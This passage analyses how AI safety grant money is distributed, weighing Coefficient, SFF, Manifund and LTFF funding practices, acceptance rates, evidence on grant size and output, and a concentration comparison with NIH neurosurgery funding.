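Muehlhauser warned that with one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars would usually sit unused for another year. A commenter, apparently Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and has sometimes been an SFF Recommender, found this hard to believe. He listed offhand five organisations that he thought could each make good use of an extra $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell.

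His other argument was about SFF, whose temporary Recommenders investigate applicants for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars, largely to organisations that seem good and short of money. He said that either this is easy to do well, in which case Coefficient should be able to do it too, or it is hard, in which case SFF may be doing harm and should stop.

Muehlhauser replied that an organisation Coefficient rates highly can have a funding gap for several reasons:

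- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from others is scarcer than Coefficient's.
- It could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
- Its needs grew soon after its last grant, and Coefficient can't re-examine every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting for Coefficient's staff to consider a renewal or expansion.

Outsiders might also not have heard about a large grant Coefficient had just approved. Muehlhauser knew things about some of SFF's grantees that made him doubt them, and he wondered whether grantmakers with more time would have chosen differently. He also pointed out that SFF responds to applications, while most of his team's new staff time would probably go into strategy and finding founders.

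The reply answers the claim that good organisations with funding gaps must mean Coefficient is failing to do something easy, but it doesn't show that the gaps are harmless. An organisation may be waiting in a queue because Coefficient is short of staff, or it may fall below Coefficient's standard because Coefficient prefers other uses for the money. Grant lists don't show which reason applies. Later grants might help a little, since a large award to one of the five within a year or so would suggest that delay had been the problem.

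Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five organisations both sides were discussing, most of them within the previous year. Giving the five another $50 million would probably concentrate the field's money further, so someone who thinks good organisations are underfunded may want the opposite of someone who thinks the largest ones get too much.

### Smaller donors and part-time grantmakers

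Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours and a Recommender in SFF's 2024 round, argued that year that Open Philanthropy was large and short of staff, so it could easily miss individuals, urgent requests and new organisations that needed less than $250,000. He suggested that small donors could find promising groups early and pass them on to Open Philanthropy.

If small donors are good at finding groups that the large funder misses, its omissions don't matter much. Timaeus, for example, got its first money through Manifund and later received a much larger grant from Open Philanthropy. But small donors may miss some good groups too, and those groups don't appear in the grant lists.

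Todd's claim that some organisations faced a higher standard for funding bears more directly on whether money is badly distributed. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Good Ventures, had stopped funding several kinds of work, and many think tanks outside the US didn't want to seem influenced by an American funder. Todd guessed that organisations in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and estimated that the standard they faced in SFF's round was 1.5 to 3 times higher.

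If he was right, moving money towards them would have done more good, whatever their size. But this was one participant's estimate, and checking it would require both funders to rate the same applicants on the same scale. Many of the organisations he suggested to donors were also well known, such as METR, Lightcone and the Center for AI Safety. He would have been happy to see SecureBio get $1 million from SFF instead of $250,000.

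Manifund argued in 2026 for giving budgets to many part-time grantmakers. It thinks many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. Any one grantmaker sees only part of the field, it argues, and many people have specialised knowledge or contacts that let them spot a few good opportunities. It also considers adding regrantors easier than expanding a foundation's staff. With $5 million, it would start about 35 regrantors on budgets of $50,000 or $200,000.

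Manifund's main evidence is a list of successes, starting with Timaeus. Manifund calculates that if the original $143,000 had been an investment in a startup, its stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million by the time of Resolution's grant. That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting in total.

Manifund picked these examples because they turned out well, but if one success really repaid the whole programme, it would cover the failures too. A bigger problem is that the valuation counts a later grant as the return. Resolution's $160 million shows that the team convinced another funder, not that its research made AI safer. Timaeus might also have found its first $143,000 elsewhere.

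Professional funders have successes too, so a fair comparison would cover every grant that both groups made in the same period. Manifund's public dashboard of all its regrants would supply its half of the data. The comparison should also include the regrantors' time, because many of Manifund's best regrantors have worked at AI laboratories and grantmaking may take time from other useful work.

### The missing applicants

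A list of grants doesn't show how many applicants the funder rejected. Among programmes that publish application numbers, acceptance rates vary widely and depend on which applicants each programme counts. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications to its Alignment Project, which combines public and private money. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

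| Programme | Share of all applications funded | Share funded after an initial screening |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), January 2022 to April 2023 | 37.4% | 50.0% |
| UK AISI's Alignment Project | Under 7.5% | 59% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 6.4% | No figure |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 5.7% | 7.5% |

Some screenings were stricter than others. The LTFF's 50% leaves out applications that the fund rejected without a full review, while UK AISI's 59% covers only a shortlist of about one in eight applications. For grantmaking.ai, the second figure leaves out the 143 applications that reviewers screened out.

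The LTFF funded applicants at more than six times grantmaking.ai's rate, even though it was the one clearly short of money. Bergal and colleagues reported that by July 2023 it had just under $1 million in reserve, after spending about $1 million a month that spring, and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard. In contrast, an organiser of the grantmaking.ai round thought there was plenty of money but a lack of great applicants. A low acceptance rate can therefore reflect many weak applications, and good projects can go unfunded even when the rate is high.

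The organiser's remark is also an incomplete account of that round. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications, and funding them all at the round's average grant of about $30,000 would have cost roughly $2.8 million, nearly three times the budget.

Application records also help explain changes over time. The LTFF received 35 applications a month in late 2021 and 90 a month in early 2023. It raised its standard at the end of 2022 because less money was available, and it estimated that the new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Someone with only the list of grants could mistake the effect of the higher standard for a decline in the quality of applicants. To judge whether the fund had rejected the right people, one would also need its ratings and some record of what the rejected applicants did next.

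### Budgets, other income and results

Even a complete list of applicants would not show how much money each already had. An organisation with no grant from Coefficient could be fully funded by others or about to close. *We're building grantmaking.ai* says that outsiders can't tell which projects are already funded, and describes profiles where organisations can record how long their money will last and where else they have applied. In its first round, the platform asked applicants to update their pages if they received other funding, and required grantees to post brief public updates every quarter. Such records would help test the budget explanation, though people raising money have a reason to make their needs look urgent.

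Data on what grants achieve are the hardest to get. Studies of science funding have compared results with grant size, usually by counting publications. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) looked at university researchers in three disciplines who had grants from a Canadian research council. They counted each researcher's articles, citations and highly cited articles over four years. Impact rose only weakly with funding, and researchers with large grants had less impact per dollar.

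*The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, a 2023 study of life science and medicine, found that researchers with larger grants tended to contribute to more emerging topics, but that the smallest grants produced the most emerging topics for the money.

There are also good arguments for large grants. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) notes that past performance is a good predictor of future performance, that small groups often lack the critical mass for major advances, and that some research needs expensive shared facilities. In AI safety, computing could be one such facility. The Canadian and Japanese results measure output relative to grant size, so they may leave out the cost of choosing among many small applicants.

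No comparable study of AI safety grants seems to exist. Counts of papers and citations would measure some technical research but would be a poor measure of policy work or training. They also wouldn't show whether the work had reduced the risk of a catastrophe, which is most of these funders' goal.

### A comparison with medical research

*National Institutes of Health funding to neurosurgery departments, FY2015–FY2025* (Lawson McLean, Kahr and Senft, 2026) applies several of the same measures to NIH grants, which helps show whether AI safety money is unusually concentrated. The ten largest recipients held between 54% and 61% of each year's NIH money, compared with 35–39% in SFF's main rounds from 2024 to 2026. The Gini coefficient for the NIH grants was 0.54 to 0.58, slightly above SFF's range. Their Herfindahl-Hirschman index was 408 to 651, equivalent to 15 to 25 equally funded departments,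 while SFF's rounds were equivalent to 37 to 49 equally funded recipients.

SFF's money looks less concentrated than neurosurgery money, but the figures use different units. A neurosurgery department contains many researchers, so it is more like a fiscal sponsor with several projects than one SFF entry. Counting SFF's recipients by legal payee raises its top-ten share to 42–48% and closes part of the gap. The choice of unit matters even more across the whole NIH. Lauer and Roychowdhury found that the top 10% of organisations received about 70% of research project money, while the 2018 article reported 40% for the top 10% of investigators.

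More than half of the neurosurgery money came through grants for individual research projects, so a department's total is the sum of many separate awards. But Coefficient often supports a whole organisation with one grant, so a single mistake can affect far more money. The neurosurgery awards are also recorded year by year, while SFF's and Coefficient's totals can include several years of support at once.

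The NIH also does not provide a standard for how concentrated grants should be. Lauer and Roychowdhury suggested that some inequality might be acceptable, for example if experienced researchers have larger networks and are better at asking research questions, but they called the gaps by gender and race unacceptable.
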